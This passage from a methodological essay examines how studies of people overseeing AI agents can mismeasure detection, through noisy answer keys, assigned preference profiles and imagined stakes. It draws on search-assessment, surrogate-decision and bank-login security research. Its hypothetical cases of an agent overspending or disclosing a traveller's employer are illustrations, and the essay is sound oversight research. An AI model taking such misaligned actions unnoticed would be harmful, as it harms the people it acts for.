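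The wording of the question also affects the answers. Guo and colleagues asked some participants about messages that a person would send and others about messages that an AI agent would send automatically. The second group was less tolerant of identifying details. Asking "Would you tell the hotel where you work?" could therefore produce the wrong answer key for an agent that messages the hotel by itself.

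Graded variants still have to cover the features that matter to participants. Guo and colleagues chose detail and identifiability, highlighted both in the messages and told participants to judge by them, so someone who objected to a message's tone had no way to show it. This problem is smaller when researchers script the agent's actions in advance, because they can ask about those same actions, but participants then know exactly what the agent will do.

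### Asking twice

A simple check on any of these methods is to ask again later. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, examined repeated ratings of the kind companies use to train AI systems on human feedback. They argue that many such ratings do not express a genuine preference. People may answer without having an opinion, or construct one from whatever the question brings to mind. The task can also be at fault, for instance when people misunderstand it. They consider a preference more likely to be genuine if it stays the same over time and across different wordings, predicts the person's behavior, and fits with their related attitudes.

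One person in their data rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. Another rated two descriptions of how to sabotage a nuclear reactor's safety system 100 and 0 for harm. In one dataset, when the same person rated two very similar items, the scores differed by at least 15 points 20% of the time. In another, where the items were less alike, they differed by that much 36% of the time. The researchers classified 44 inconsistent ratings of identical exchanges and attributed 25 to people having no opinion. They had selected these cases for being inconsistent, so this proportion can't be generalized to all ratings. Carelessness may also explain some of the cases, although inconsistencies persisted among people who passed attention checks.

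The inconsistency was also partly systematic. The less consistent half of raters judged content to be 13 points less harmful on average than the more consistent half. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. If oversight participants behave similarly, those with the least reliable answer keys may also raise the fewest objections.

Retests of moral judgments give a better idea of how often people change their minds. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) asked people which of two patients should receive a kidney, and repeated some of the pairs in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In the second study, the 82 participants made their usual choice 99% of the time on pairs that nearly everyone agreed about, and 86–88% of the time on controversial pairs. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins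 and colleagues, 2025) followed 404 people over three to five sessions. They departed from their usual choice 6–20% of the time, more often when the pair involved more trade-offs. *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* had people rate dilemmas about sacrificing some people to save others, then rate them again about a week later. On average, 14% moved to the opposite side of the scale.

Judgments of AI outputs may be even less stable. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared two AI responses to questions they had once asked ChatGPT. Ten of them returned three days later and preferred the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons. The figure was 74% when they had first rated one response much better and 59% when they had rated it slightly better. The sample is small, but judging responses to one's own questions is closer to everyday use than the task in the kidney studies.

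A changed answer is not necessarily worse. *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026) describes one person who rated images of their own community again after six months. Agreement between the two sets of ratings was moderate, with a weighted kappa of 0.54, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The ratings seemed to change mostly because the rater had become more sensitive to errors in the images.

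Retests also give a rough estimate of how accurate an answer key is. Suppose a person has a fixed preference between two options and each answer matches it with probability p, independently of the other answers. Two answers then agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². Agreement of 68% corresponds to a p of 80%, and agreement of 74% to a p of about 85%. The kidney studies report how often people made their usual choice, which estimates p more directly and gives 80–94%. So 85% is a realistic accuracy for a key that covers difficult judgments. It could still be too high, because people can be consistently wrong, and the casino players might have given the same two contradictory answers on every retest.

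### How a noisy key changes the score

Suppose an agent takes 100 actions, of which 40 go against what the participant really wants. The participant flags 80% of the misaligned actions and 20% of the acceptable ones, which gives a true d′ of 1.68. The answer key is correct for 85% of the actions of each kind.

The key correctly marks 34 of the 40 misaligned actions but wrongly marks 9 of the 60 acceptable ones. On average, the participant flags 80% of the 34, or 27.2, and 20% of the 9, or 1.8. That makes 29 flags among 43 marked actions, so the observed hit rate is 67%.

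The key lists the other 57 actions as acceptable, but 6 of them are actually misaligned. The participant flags 4.8 of those 6 and 10.2 of the remaining 51, so the observed false-alarm rate is 15 out of 57, or 26%. The resulting d′ is about 1.09. Errors in the key have reduced the participant's measured sensitivity by about a third, even though the participant did nothing differently.

In general, let π be the true share of misaligned actions, and let H and F be the true hit and false-alarm rates. Let s be the share of misaligned actions that the key marks correctly, and c the share of acceptable actions that it marks correctly. Then

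observed hits = [πsH + (1 − π)(1 − c)F] ÷ [πs + (1 − π)(1 − c)]

observed false alarms = [π(1 − s)H + (1 − π)cF] ÷ [π(1 − s) + (1 − π)c]

The table shows the same participant, with true rates of 80% and 20%, under different conditions.

| Share misaligned | Accuracy of the key (s and c) | Observed hits | Observed false alarms | Observed d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 100% | 80% | 20% | 1.68 |
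| 40% | 95% | 76% | 22% | 1.46 |
| 40% | 85% | 67% | 26% | 1.09 |
| 10% | 95% | 61% | 20% | 1.10 |
| 10% | 85% | 43% | 21% | 0.63 |

Errors in the answer key distort detection scores more when misaligned actions are rare. If 10 of 100 actions are misaligned and the key is 85% accurate, it will on average label 8.5 of those 10 as misaligned, along with 13.5 of the 90 acceptable actions. A perfect overseer would correctly approve those 13.5, and so would appear to miss most of the 22 actions labeled misaligned.

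The two kinds of error in the key also have different effects. Written instructions probably leave out many objections but include few false ones. If the key correctly labels only 60% of the misaligned actions but 95% of the acceptable ones, the participant in the 40% case appears to have a hit rate of 73% and a false-alarm rate of 33%. More than half of those false alarms are correct objections that the participant forgot to write down. A researcher might conclude that this person is too quick to interrupt the agent.

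Comparisons between tools are more reliable. The gap between the hit rate and the false-alarm rate shrinks by a factor that depends only on π, s and c. In the worked example, a true gap of 60 points shrinks to 41. If a second tool has a true gap of 40 points and the key is equally accurate for both, its gap shrinks to 27. The ranking stays the same, but the difference between the tools falls from 20 points to about 14, so the researchers need more participants to detect it.

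Researchers who can estimate s and c can also work backwards to the true rates. They first recover π from the share of actions that the key marks as misaligned:

π = (share marked − (1 − c)) ÷ (s + c − 1)

If 43% are marked and s and c are both 85%, this gives 0.28 ÷ 0.70, or 40%. They can then solve the two equations for H and F. However, the corrected rates depend on estimates of s and c that may be poor, and on an assumption about how the key's errors relate to the participant's flags.

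### When the errors agree with the participant

The formulas assume that errors in the key are independent of the participant's flags, given whether an action is really misaligned. This means the participant is equally likely to flag a truly misaligned action whether the key labels it correctly or not, and the same is true for acceptable actions.

This will often be false when the same person supplies both the key and the flags. A traveller who wrongly believes that they don't mind sharing their employer's name may say so in the survey and then approve the hotel form for the same reason. The approval then counts as correct, although the traveller regrets it a week later. Close calls cause a milder version of the problem, because people are most likely to make mistakes on them both in the survey and when flagging actions. In both cases the score falls less than the formulas predict.

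If participants report their preferences after seeing what the agent did, the score can also be too high. In the same example of 100 actions, with 8 misses and 12 false alarms, a participant might report their preferences perfectly except that, for half of the misses and half of the false alarms, they report a preference that matches their decision. Four misses then become correct approvals, and six false alarms become hits. Under the new key, 42 actions are misaligned, of which the participant flagged 38 (90%), and 58 are acceptable, of which they flagged 6 (10%). The observed d′ is 2.57, above the true value of 1.68.

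This can happen without dishonesty. People may want to be consistent, or they may take the agent's choice as a sign of what is normal and construct a preference that fits it. Experiments on choice blindness, in which people defend choices they never made, suggest that they may not notice they are doing this. The privacy study by Zhang and colleagues collected harm ratings last, so someone who had just preferred the agent's message had a reason to rate its contents as harmless. It is unknown how much this affected the results.

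Seeing the agent's output can also make the key more accurate. A traveller may realise they care about their employer's name only when they see it on the form. If they approve the form and later object to it, the objection reflects their actual preference, so the approval is correctly scored as a miss even though it first looked like a success.

Asking participants for their preferences before the agent starts prevents them from adjusting their answers to their decisions, but it draws their attention to whatever the researchers ask about. Participants may also flag actions to match their earlier answers, although people sometimes override rules they stated in advance. In Ellis and Huang's study, participants could similarly have matched their new choices to their own instructions to make the agent look accurate, so the researchers did not tell them that these choices would serve as the standard.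 An oversight study could likewise ask about the agent's actions some days before the agent starts, among many other questions about travel, without saying what the answers are for.

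## How well people judge by someone else's preferences

A participant who memorises the whole travel profile may still know very little about the traveller. The profile covers early flights, connections and the employer's name, but a real traveller would also have preferences about airlines, neighbourhoods and hotels. When one of the agent's choices depends on these unstated preferences, the participant has to guess, and the easiest guess is what they would want themselves.

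Search engine companies have long had a similar problem, because they pay assessors to judge whether results suit a query that someone else typed. Researchers have compared these judgments with those of the people who wanted the information.

### Search queries and their owners

In *Differences in Search Engine Evaluations Between Query Owners and Non-Owners*, Chouldechova and Mease (2013) asked paid US assessors to pick queries from their own Google histories that they had made for personal reasons. This produced 23,530 queries over 19 weeks. The researchers then ran six experiments, each using 4,420 to 5,000 of the queries. They sent each query to its owner and to five other assessors chosen at random. Assessors saw two lists of ten results side by side and picked the one they would prefer if they had made the search. Nothing on the screen indicated whose query it was, so owners had to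 recognise their own.

In five of the experiments, the researchers knew which list was better on average because they had made the other one by spoiling Google's ranking or altering the query. Assessors scored +1 for picking the better list, 0 for no preference and −1 for picking the worse one.

Owners had higher average scores than strangers in all five experiments, although the difference was statistically significant in only three. The score is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones. Average scores ranged from 0.03 to 0.37, and owners led by a small margin of 0.003 to 0.049, or at most about five percentage points.

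Even a small lead can save a lot of work. The table gives the smallest number of assessors needed to show that one list was better than the other.

| How the worse list differed | Owners needed | Strangers needed |
|---|---|---|
| Google's results 42–50 replaced results 12–20 | 19 | 24 |
| Two results from places 2–5 swapped with two from places 6–10 | 191 | 322 |
| Results 11 and 12 moved up to second and third place | 60 | 60 |
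| In a list of lower-ranked results, result 21 moved up to fifth place | 1,381 | 1,545 |
| Results came from the query without its third word | 24 | 43 |

The kind of error strangers made depended on how the worse list was produced. When it contained results 42–50, strangers had no preference more often than owners did. When it came from the shortened query, they picked it more often, perhaps because they didn't know how much the missing word mattered.

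Some of the owners' lead may come from memory. In three of the experiments, the better list was Google's actual top ten, which owners may have seen when they first searched. But owners still did better in the experiment with results 42–50, which avoided this problem. The scoring may also have missed some of what owners knew, because the answer key came from Google's ranking. An owner who had good personal reasons to prefer the "worse" list was marked wrong.

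The sixth experiment tested a real change that Google was considering. Strangers judged it fairly negatively, while owners were roughly neutral. Data from people using the search engine had also been much more neutral than ratings from earlier assessors. The result is hard to evaluate because Chouldechova and Mease could not reveal what the change was, but it suggests that strangers' ratings can lead to a different verdict on a product, as well as being noisier than owners' ratings.

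The gap between owners' and strangers' judgments could be much wider for AI agents than for web search. Most people can tell that a page about the wrong topic is a bad search result, so strangers share much of the owner's standard. Chouldechova and Mease expected a larger gap once search engines tailored results to each person, and thought strangers' judgments might then become "completely useless for many experiments". An agent booking a trip to suit one traveller is closer to tailored search than to ordinary search.

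### Low agreement and stable rankings

In *Relevance assessment*, Bailey, Craswell and colleagues (2008) examined whether it matters that strangers disagree with owners. They compared three groups of judges. "Gold" judges had written the search topics and were experts in the task, "silver" judges were experts who had not written the topics, and "bronze" judges were neither. The groups agreed little about which documents were relevant, but switching from one group's judgments to another's changed search systems' scores and rankings only slightly, though consistently. Bailey and colleagues still preferred gold judges and doubted that bronze judges could replace them.

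*Variations in Relevance Judgments* (2025) had two new annotators re-judge every topic in an established test collection. Again, agreement was low and the ranking of systems stayed stable.

This is less reassuring for studies with assigned preferences, because judges have a different role in them. Search researchers use judges to measure systems, so a judge's mistakes are noise that largely averages out over many topics, whereas oversight researchers measure the judges themselves. If strangers misunderstand what the traveller wants in a third of bookings, that misunderstanding affects their hit and false-alarm rates, and averaging over more bookings doesn't remove it. Such a study might still rank two tools correctly while getting the levels wrong, but only if both tools leave strangers equally ignorant of what the traveller wants.

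Owners make mistakes too. In *On the Ordering of Pooled Web Pages, Gold Assessments, and Bronze Assessments*, Sakai, Tao and colleagues wrote search topics and, as the gold judges, judged 10,333 pairs of topics and documents. Two bronze judges also judged each pair, and they accepted more documents as relevant. When the researchers reconsidered documents that they had rejected and bronze judges had accepted, they decided that almost half were relevant. They also concluded that the motivation and training of bronze judges may matter more than whether a judge wrote the topic. In an oversight study, some of a stranger's apparent misses could likewise be errors in the owner's answer key.

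### What a fuller description adds

The strangers in Chouldechova and Mease's experiments saw a query but no description of what the searcher was trying to do. A preference profile gives participants more information. Sakai and colleagues cite a 2008 experiment by Kinney and colleagues in which non-specialists judged results for specialist queries. Their labels were shallow and inaccurate, but improved when the judges could read experts' statements of the searcher's intent.

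Thomas, Spielman and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models can Accurately Predict Searcher Preferences*, tried something similar with GPT-4 as the judge. They gave the model longer accounts of the topics. For a query about the Hubble telescope's achievements, for example, the account ruled out pages covering only the telescope's shortcomings and repairs. Adding such accounts raised agreement with the people who wrote the topics by only 0.06 in kappa, and adding a shorter description raised it by 0.01. Asking the model to rate topic and trustworthiness separately before giving an overall verdict raised it by 0.21. Thomas and colleagues suggest that the model may already have known enough about these subjects, so the result doesn't show that people would benefit as little from the longer accounts.

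At Microsoft's search engine Bing, the same researchers compared human assessors with searchers who had rated results for their own queries. Closely supervised and trained crowd workers were 19% more accurate than typical ones, and Microsoft employees were 24% more accurate, so strangers can get better at judging what a searcher prefers. However, Thomas and colleagues warn that collecting more labels doesn't help when all the assessors share a misunderstanding. For example, some people type a query just to reach a particular website, and assessors who don't realise this will undervalue that website, however many of them there are. Similarly, recruiting more participants wouldn't reveal the traveller's unwritten preferences.

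*Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?* (Dong, Hu and Collier, 2024) tested how well people judge from a sparse profile. Crowd workers read a description of a real survey respondent, mostly demographic facts, and predicted which of two answers that person had given. Three workers judged each of 300 cases. The majority was right 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In the 42 cases where the workers were most confident, they were right 71% of the time.

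Dong and colleagues attribute much of the difficulty to what profiles leave out. Knowing that someone is a doctor, for instance, gives little idea of what they like to drink. They also tested AI models, whose accuracy depended heavily on whether the profile contained the answer. GPT-4 was right 64% of the time on the survey questions but 95% on a dataset in which one response openly reflected a trait in the profile. If a profile mentions enjoying outdoor activities, it is easy to choose between "I love hiking" and a preference for watching films indoors. The researchers regard this as closer to following an instruction than to understanding a person.

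The travel profile contains preferences about travel, so participants should do better with it than the crowd workers did with demographics. They might do better still if it included the reasons for those preferences. The information scientist Pia Borlund developed simulated work tasks for this purpose. Participants in a search study get a short story about a situation in which they would need the information, instead of just a question. The profile could likewise describe a traveller who sleeps badly before early flights and once fell asleep in a client meeting as a result. A participant could then infer that a red-eye flight the night before a meeting would also be a bad idea, even though the profile doesn't mention red-eyes.

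Russell and Grimes write in *Assigned tasks are not the same as self-chosen Web search tasks* that participants have to understand and believe such stories, and find them engaging enough to take on the need as if it were their own. Russell and Grimes also measured how differently people search when the need really is their own, by having 401 people do a mixture of assigned searches and searches of their choice at home.

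| Average per search task | Own task | Assigned task |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 287 seconds | 154 seconds |
| Distinct queries | 1.36 | 1.83 |
| Uses of the back button | 3.08 | 1.5 |

People spent nearly twice as long on their own tasks as on assigned ones but tried fewer distinct queries. They kept returning to the same page of results to explore from there. They described their own goals loosely. One person wanted to find a leather jacket, while a typical assigned task asked for a man's watch, as a gift, for less than $200. Russell and Grimes suggest that people may work out what would satisfy them during the search, and that someone with no real interest in an assigned topic may accept any plausible answer.

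Some of the difference between assigned tasks and people's own tasks may come from the subject matter. The assigned tasks that Russell and Grimes analysed involved finding local businesses, products and images, while people could choose any subject for their own tasks. Russell and Grimes still recommend assigned tasks for testing features of an interface.

An assigned profile could change how people supervise an agent in much the same way. A participant with the profile can check that the fare is within the $60 limit and move on. Someone booking their own trip has no such stopping point, and might look at the hotel's photos and discover that they don't want to sleep above a bar. A study that assigns preferences could therefore measure accurately how people check a limit but miss most of what they do when they look over their own bookings.

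### Relatives who choose for patients

Even with a detailed profile, a participant would know less about the traveller than the traveller's husband or wife does. Medical researchers have studied how well people judge the preferences of someone they know closely. When a patient can't make decisions, doctors often rely on a surrogate, usually a relative or someone the patient has named. The surrogate is supposed to choose what the patient would have chosen.

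*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006) combines 16 studies with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. According to *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, patients said whether they would want treatments such as ventilation or resuscitation in imagined situations, and surrogates independently predicted their answers. Across 151 situations and 19,526 pairs of answers, surrogates were right 68% of the time. They were no more accurate when the patient had chosen them or when the two had discussed the patient's wishes beforehand.

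The second result is more worrying for assigned preferences, because a conversation about what someone wants is a kind of spoken profile. But those conversations may have been vague, or about situations other than the ones in the studies.

The 68% accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing how varied the patients' answers were. If 68% of patients refused a treatment, a surrogate who always predicted refusal would be just as accurate without knowing anything about the patient. But most people have never had to decide about life support, so many patients may have formed their answers on the spot, and no surrogate could predict those perfectly. People can probably predict their partner's preferences better for familiar choices, such as whether to take a 6 a.m. flight.

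Accuracy also depends on the cases being judged. *Family decision making at end of life*, another review, found that surrogates predicted more accurately in more extreme scenarios. For the same reason, participants in an oversight study would seem more accurate if the agent's mistakes were all blatant.

When surrogates don't know what the patient wants, they often use their own wishes as a guide, which psychologists call projection. Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney (2019), in *On the Likelihood of Surrogates Conforming to the Substituted Judgment Standard*, asked 153 people in romantic relationships to make imagined end-of-life decisions for themselves and to predict what their partners would decide. Participants expected their partners to choose much as they would. This alone doesn't prove projection, since couples may really be alike, but people interviewed for *A mixed methods investigation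 of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* described doing it. Nearly all of them aimed to follow their partner's wishes, but when unsure of those wishes, some relied on what they would decide for themselves.

Written instructions don't entirely prevent this. *Reconstruction of patients' treatment preferences in disorders of consciousness* reports that surrogates and doctors occasionally argue that a patient's advance directive doesn't apply to the current situation. If the patient left no statement, they reason from the patient's personality and life history. A participant in the travel study might similarly decide that a traveller who wants their employer's name kept private would reveal it to get half-price rooms.

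Projection is sensible when people want similar things, but it works less well for preferences that vary from person to person. In the study by Guo and colleagues, pairs of people agreed on an average of 59% of an agent's messages. If each person objected to half the messages, one judging for the other by their own taste would have a hit rate of 59% and a false-alarm rate of 41%, for a d′ of about 0.5. If both kinds of error were equally likely, the surrogates' 68% accuracy would correspond to a d′ of about 0.9, and the crowd workers' 63% to about 0.7. All of these are well below the 1.7 of the imagined participant described earlier, who had a clear standard to check against, though the tasks are too different for a precise comparison.

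### Explicit and unstated violations

Participants have to guess when the misaligned action goes against a preference that the profile leaves out (an unstated violation), but not when it breaks something written in the profile (an explicit violation). Many cases fall between the two, because the profile mentions the subject but not the details.

| What the agent does | What the profile contains | A stranger with the profile | The traveller |
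|---|---|---|---|
| Pays $90 extra for a nonstop flight | A limit of $60 | Can compare the two numbers | Knows it is too much |
| Books a 7:45 a.m. departure | A dislike of early flights | Has to guess what counts as early | Knows whether 7:45 is too early |
| Picks an airline that once lost the traveller's luggage | Nothing | Has no reason to object | Objects on seeing the name |
| Picks a hotel far from the centre | Nothing | May object | Is pleased, because a sister lives nearby |

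If the stranger flagged the hotel, that would be a false alarm. So a stranger's ignorance can cause both kinds of error, and a tool that encourages people to look harder won't prevent either.

Studies that assign preferences tend to include only explicit violations, because an invented traveller has no preferences or history with airlines beyond what the profile states. Scoring participants on anything the profile leaves out would be unfair. Researchers could instead base the profile on a real person and ask that person to judge the agent's actions, but strangers would then misjudge some actions however carefully they checked.

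Agents probably also violate explicit instructions less often than they make other mistakes. They can read the same instructions as the participant, and current agents should rarely overlook a plain limit of $60. Even GPT-4, a much older model, did well in Dong and colleagues' tests when the profile contained the answer. Software could also check a numerical limit automatically. People would then mostly need to catch mistakes that the instructions didn't cover.

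A hit rate from a study with only explicit violations can therefore be too high for ordinary use. Let u be the share of misaligned actions that are unstated violations. Then

overall hit rate = (1 − u) × hit rate for explicit violations + u × hit rate for unstated violations

Suppose people catch 80% of explicit violations and 40% of unstated ones. A study with only explicit violations would find a catch rate of 80%. The rate in ordinary use would be 60% if half the violations were unstated, and 50% if three quarters were.

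A secretary who books a manager's trips would catch a smaller share of unstated violations than of stated ones because the secretary doesn't know all the manager's preferences. People who supervise their own agents know their own preferences, but they catch an unstated violation only if the tool shows the relevant detail and they realise that they mind it. They will easily notice some details, such as the name of an airline they hate, and could catch those violations more often than participants catch violations of a written limit. The study would then underestimate how well people supervise their own agents in such cases. Other details are easier to miss, such as the private facts in the messages that Zhang and colleagues tested.

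The share of violations that are unstated can also change which tool looks better. Suppose tool A highlights every booking that breaks a written rule, and tool B shows a full summary of the trip with photos of the hotel. With tool A, people catch 90% of explicit violations but only 40% of unstated ones, because they trust the highlighting and skim the rest. With tool B, they catch 80% and 55%. A study with only explicit violations would favour tool A by ten percentage points. The tools tie when 40% of violations are unstated, and tool B does better when the share is higher.

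## How people act when the stakes are imagined

A participant may know exactly what the traveller wants and still not mind much when the agent gets it wrong. The traveller pays $30 too much for a nonstop flight and the hotel learns where they work, but the participant loses nothing. If the researchers invented the traveller, nobody loses anything. A secretary also acts for someone else, but guards a real manager's money and has to face the manager afterwards.

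Computer security researchers have the same problem. They want to know how people protect their passwords but can't easily put real passwords at risk, so they often ask participants to pretend to be someone else.

### Whose bank account

*The Emperor's New Security Indicators* (Schechter, Dhamija and colleagues, 2007) tested whether playing a role changes how careful people are. The study asked 67 customers of one bank to look up details on its website, such as the date of the last statement. Nineteen played a doctor banking with a test account. Another 20 played the same doctor, but their instructions added that the doctor wanted to keep the password out of the wrong hands. The remaining 28 logged in to their own accounts.

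After one ordinary login, each participant logged in three more times and met a clearer sign of forgery each time:

1. The padlock and the "https" that indicate a secure connection disappeared from the browser.
2. A maintenance notice replaced the picture that the customer had chosen for the login page. The bank had repeatedly told customers not to log in without seeing their picture.
3. A full-page browser warning advised against continuing to the site.

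The researchers only made the connection look insecure, so the passwords were never in danger. The table gives the number of participants who entered a password anyway. The totals shrink because the researchers excluded participants whose responses they couldn't confirm.

| Sign of forgery | Played the doctor | Played the security-conscious doctor | Used their own account |
|---|---|---|---|
| No padlock or "https" | 18 of 18 | 18 of 18 | 27 of 27 |
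| Picture missing | 18 of 18 | 17 of 17 | 23 of 25 (92%) |
| Full-page warning | 10 of 18 (56%) | 12 of 17 (71%) | 8 of 22 (36%) |

Schechter and colleagues conclude that people behave less securely when they play a role. They counted how many signs each person ignored before first refusing to log in. People using their own accounts ignored fewer than the two role-playing groups combined (p = 0.037) and fewer than those playing the security-conscious doctor (p = 0.038). But they did not ignore significantly fewer than those playing the ordinary doctor (p = 0.184). This is the cleanest comparison, because those two groups differed only in whose account they used.

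With so few people, the size of the effect is very uncertain. At the full-page warning, the share who entered a password was 19 percentage points higher among people playing the ordinary doctor than among those using their own accounts. A rough 95% confidence interval for that difference runs from 11 points lower to 50 points higher. The researchers ran four comparisons between groups, and neither of the two significant results would remain significant after a standard correction for multiple comparisons.

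Some of the data could also be read differently. The researchers dropped three people from the own-account group at the last step because they reported entering their passwords but the software recorded nothing. The share of the group that entered a password at the warning was 32% if the software was right and 44% if the participants were. A few role-players forgot their instructions and logged in to their own accounts, but the researchers still counted them as role-players, which could have hidden part of a real difference between the groups.

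The extra paragraph about security had no detectable benefit. People who read it did slightly worse than the other role-players, though this could easily be chance. Schechter and colleagues suggest that the hint was too subtle, or that longer instructions made participants more aware that they were playing a part. In an earlier study they describe, Whalen and Inkpen gave people invented credit card details and asked them to treat the data as their own. Many never checked whether a page was secure, because "it was not their own data". Adding "this traveller cares a lot about privacy" to a profile might likewise do little to make participants care.

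### Noticing a sign and acting on it

All 27 people who used their own accounts entered their passwords even though the padlock was missing, and nobody in any group mentioned the padlock when asked about difficulties with the task. Real stakes can make people more cautious about a sign only if they notice it and know what it means.

A full-page warning is hard to overlook, so the role-players who continued had probably seen it and decided to go on. In signal detection theory, this means their response criterion was higher, and the refusal rates give a rough estimate of how much. People using their own accounts refused to log in 64% of the time, and people playing the ordinary doctor 44% of the time. The z-scores of these hit rates are 0.35 and −0.14, a difference of 0.49. The ideal criterion is ln β ÷ d′, so if both groups could tell forged pages from genuine ones equally well, with a d′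 of 1.68, the difference in ln β is 0.49 × 1.68, or 0.82. That makes β about 2.3 times as high for the role-players. They behaved as if falling for a forgery, relative to refusing a genuine page, were less than half as bad for them as for people using their own accounts.

This calculation assumes a value for d′ because each participant had only one ordinary login, which is too few to give a useful false-alarm rate. People using their own accounts may have been better at recognising forgeries, or more willing to stop whenever anything looked odd.

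Schechter and colleagues still think role-play may be useful for comparing security tools if every group plays the same role. But a change in people's criterion can alter the comparison even when it affects everyone the same way. For example, people might have a d′ of 2.0 with tool A and 1.5 with tool B, and set their criterion ideally for the stakes they perceive.

| How bad a miss seems, compared with a false alarm | β | Hits with tool A | Hits with tool B | False alarms with tool A | False alarms with tool B |
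|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five times as bad | 1/5 | 96% | 97% | 42% | 63% |
| Equally bad | 1 | 84% | 77% | 16% | 23% |
| A fifth as bad | 5 | 58% | 37% | 4% | 3% |

These figures assume that misaligned and acceptable actions are equally common. Tool A is better by the same amount in every row. But people who care a lot about misses catch nearly everything with both tools, so tool A's advantage shows only as fewer false alarms. People who care little about misses catch 21 percentage points more with tool A. A study that reports only hits could find a large difference among role-players and none among people with real stakes. Reporting d′ solves this, unless the stakes also affect how hard people look.

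### The pressure of being in a study

Patrick (2007), in *Commentary on Research on New Security Indicators*, argued that the experiment was biased in every group, including the one that used real accounts. Participants had come to a university building to "help make online banking better", and they could help only by doing the banking. Patrick thought they would try to please the researchers, concentrate on finishing the tasks and defer to the people in charge, and that each of these would lead them to log in regardless of what appeared on the screen. Patrick therefore concluded that the study overestimated how often people ignore security indicators in everyday life.

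Patrick also objected to the choice of participants. Three people refused to sign the consent form because they were worried about their banking data. Another five said they had forgotten their passwords or the answers to their security questions, which may have been a polite excuse. A colleague of one of the researchers replied that people often do forget passwords, and that someone who worries about privacy isn't necessarily good at spotting forged pages.

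The absence of these people can't explain the main result. If the three who refused had used their own accounts and all stopped at the missing picture, 23 of 28 participants (82%) would still have entered their passwords. If all eight missing people had stopped there, the figure would be 70%.

The pressure to finish is harder to dismiss, because refusing to log in meant leaving a task undone in front of the people who had set it, although participants would have received their $25 anyway. Schechter and colleagues acknowledge this, but also list reasons people might have been more careful than usual. Participants knew that someone was observing them and may have guessed that the study was about security. They also had no bill to pay that day, whereas a real customer may badly need to log in. The direction of the overall bias is therefore unclear.

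Pressure that affects everyone equally can still hide a difference between groups. If the setting pushes nearly everyone to log in, as it may have done when the picture was missing, people with something to lose will log in about as often as people with nothing to lose.

Patrick suggested making the login incidental. Participants would prepare an investment plan and at some point need to look up what was in their bank account. Anyone who didn't want to log in could skip that step and stay in the study. An oversight study could similarly give participants other work while the agent books the trip, so that catching its mistakes is not the obvious purpose of the session.

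### The missing picture outside the laboratory

In *Studying the Effectiveness of Security Images in Internet Banking*, Lee and Bauer ran the test outside the classroom. In 2013, they recruited people online to try a new banking website, which was actually a simulation. Most participants logged in from home or work five times over at least five days to report deposits, and the account contained their pay for the study. At the last login, an "under maintenance" image replaced their security picture. Of the 482 people who finished, 73% entered their passwords anyway.

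Lee and Bauer also describe a study by Herzberg and Margulies, who simulated attacks on a system that computer science students used to submit their coursework. The students could earn bonus points for detecting attacks.

| Participants | Account | Setting | Detected the problem or refused to log in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-players in the study by Schechter and colleagues | Invented | Classroom | 0 of 35 |
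| People using their own accounts in the same study | Their own bank account | Classroom | 2 of 25 (8%) |
| Participants in the study by Lee and Bauer | A simulated account containing their pay | Home or work | 130 of 482 (27%) |
| Students in the study by Herzberg and Margulies | Their own coursework account | Everyday use | About 60% |

Lee and Bauer's participants were more careful than people using their real bank accounts, so the reality of the account can't be all that mattered. This fits Patrick's argument, because someone at home could wait and try again later without an experimenter in the next room. But the studies differ in other ways too. Lee and Bauer's login page told participants every time not to enter their password if they didn't recognise the picture. Herzberg and Margulies warned their students about attacks and excluded the 26% who made no effort to detect them.

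Lee and Bauer also tried to make participants care more by paying one group double. In that group, 78% entered their passwords, compared with 75% in the standard group. This isn't a good test of whether money makes people careful, because participants were paid for reporting the deposits, so higher pay gave them more reason to log in. In Smith's terms, the reward wasn't salient for detecting the forgery.

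Another group read that banking websites had been under attack and that they would lose their payment if someone broke into their account. In this group, 68% entered their passwords, which was not significantly different from the standard group. But with about 40 people in each group, a reduction of 20 percentage points could have gone undetected.

Some participants thought the missing picture was part of the test. One wrote that "had this been my actual bank account I would have exited". Only a handful gave such explanations, and it's hard to know whether they would have left. LERSSE, a computer security research group, found something similar when it repeated an earlier laboratory study of browser warnings. Its summary, *The Lab Study Troubles* (2011), reports a large gap between what people did in the laboratory and what they said they would do at home. Participants explained that the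 laboratory felt safe. This supports Patrick, but only if people can predict their own behaviour.

### What people say about their own computers

People predict that they will install software updates sooner than they actually do. In *Asking for a Friend*, Redmiles, Zhu and colleagues (2018) showed survey participants one of 11 real update messages from programs such as Firefox and Flash Player and asked how soon they would install the update. They compared 2,092 answers with records of 517,932 installations of the same updates.

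Survey respondents said they would install the update within a week, but most users took a few weeks. The real gap is probably larger, because the records left out computers that were never updated. The survey also took place years after the messages appeared, so habits may have changed.

When the researchers asked people what they would recommend to a friend, they said to update immediately. Thinking about someone else therefore made people stricter, whereas playing the doctor seems to have made them laxer. This may be because advisers don't bear the inconvenience of following their own advice. A role-player at a forged login page has to give up on a task to protect the doctor, while someone advising a friend doesn't have to restart the friend's computer.

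The survey did better at identifying what influences people. Those who usually installed updates promptly were faster in both the survey and the records, although the survey exaggerated this relationship. But the effects it found for a message's length, or for whether the message mentioned a restart, bore no consistent relation to what had happened on real computers. Redmiles and colleagues suggest that people may not have read the messages closely, or may not know which details influence them.

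Password choices seem to carry over from studies to real life somewhat better. Redmiles and colleagues describe a study by Fahl and colleagues, who compared passwords that participants made up for the study with their real ones. The two matched in character for 46% of participants. The match improved when the researchers left out people who admitted that they hadn't behaved normally. Choosing a password is a habit that people can repeat without feeling any danger, which may be why password studies work at all.

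### Votes, job applications and electric shocks

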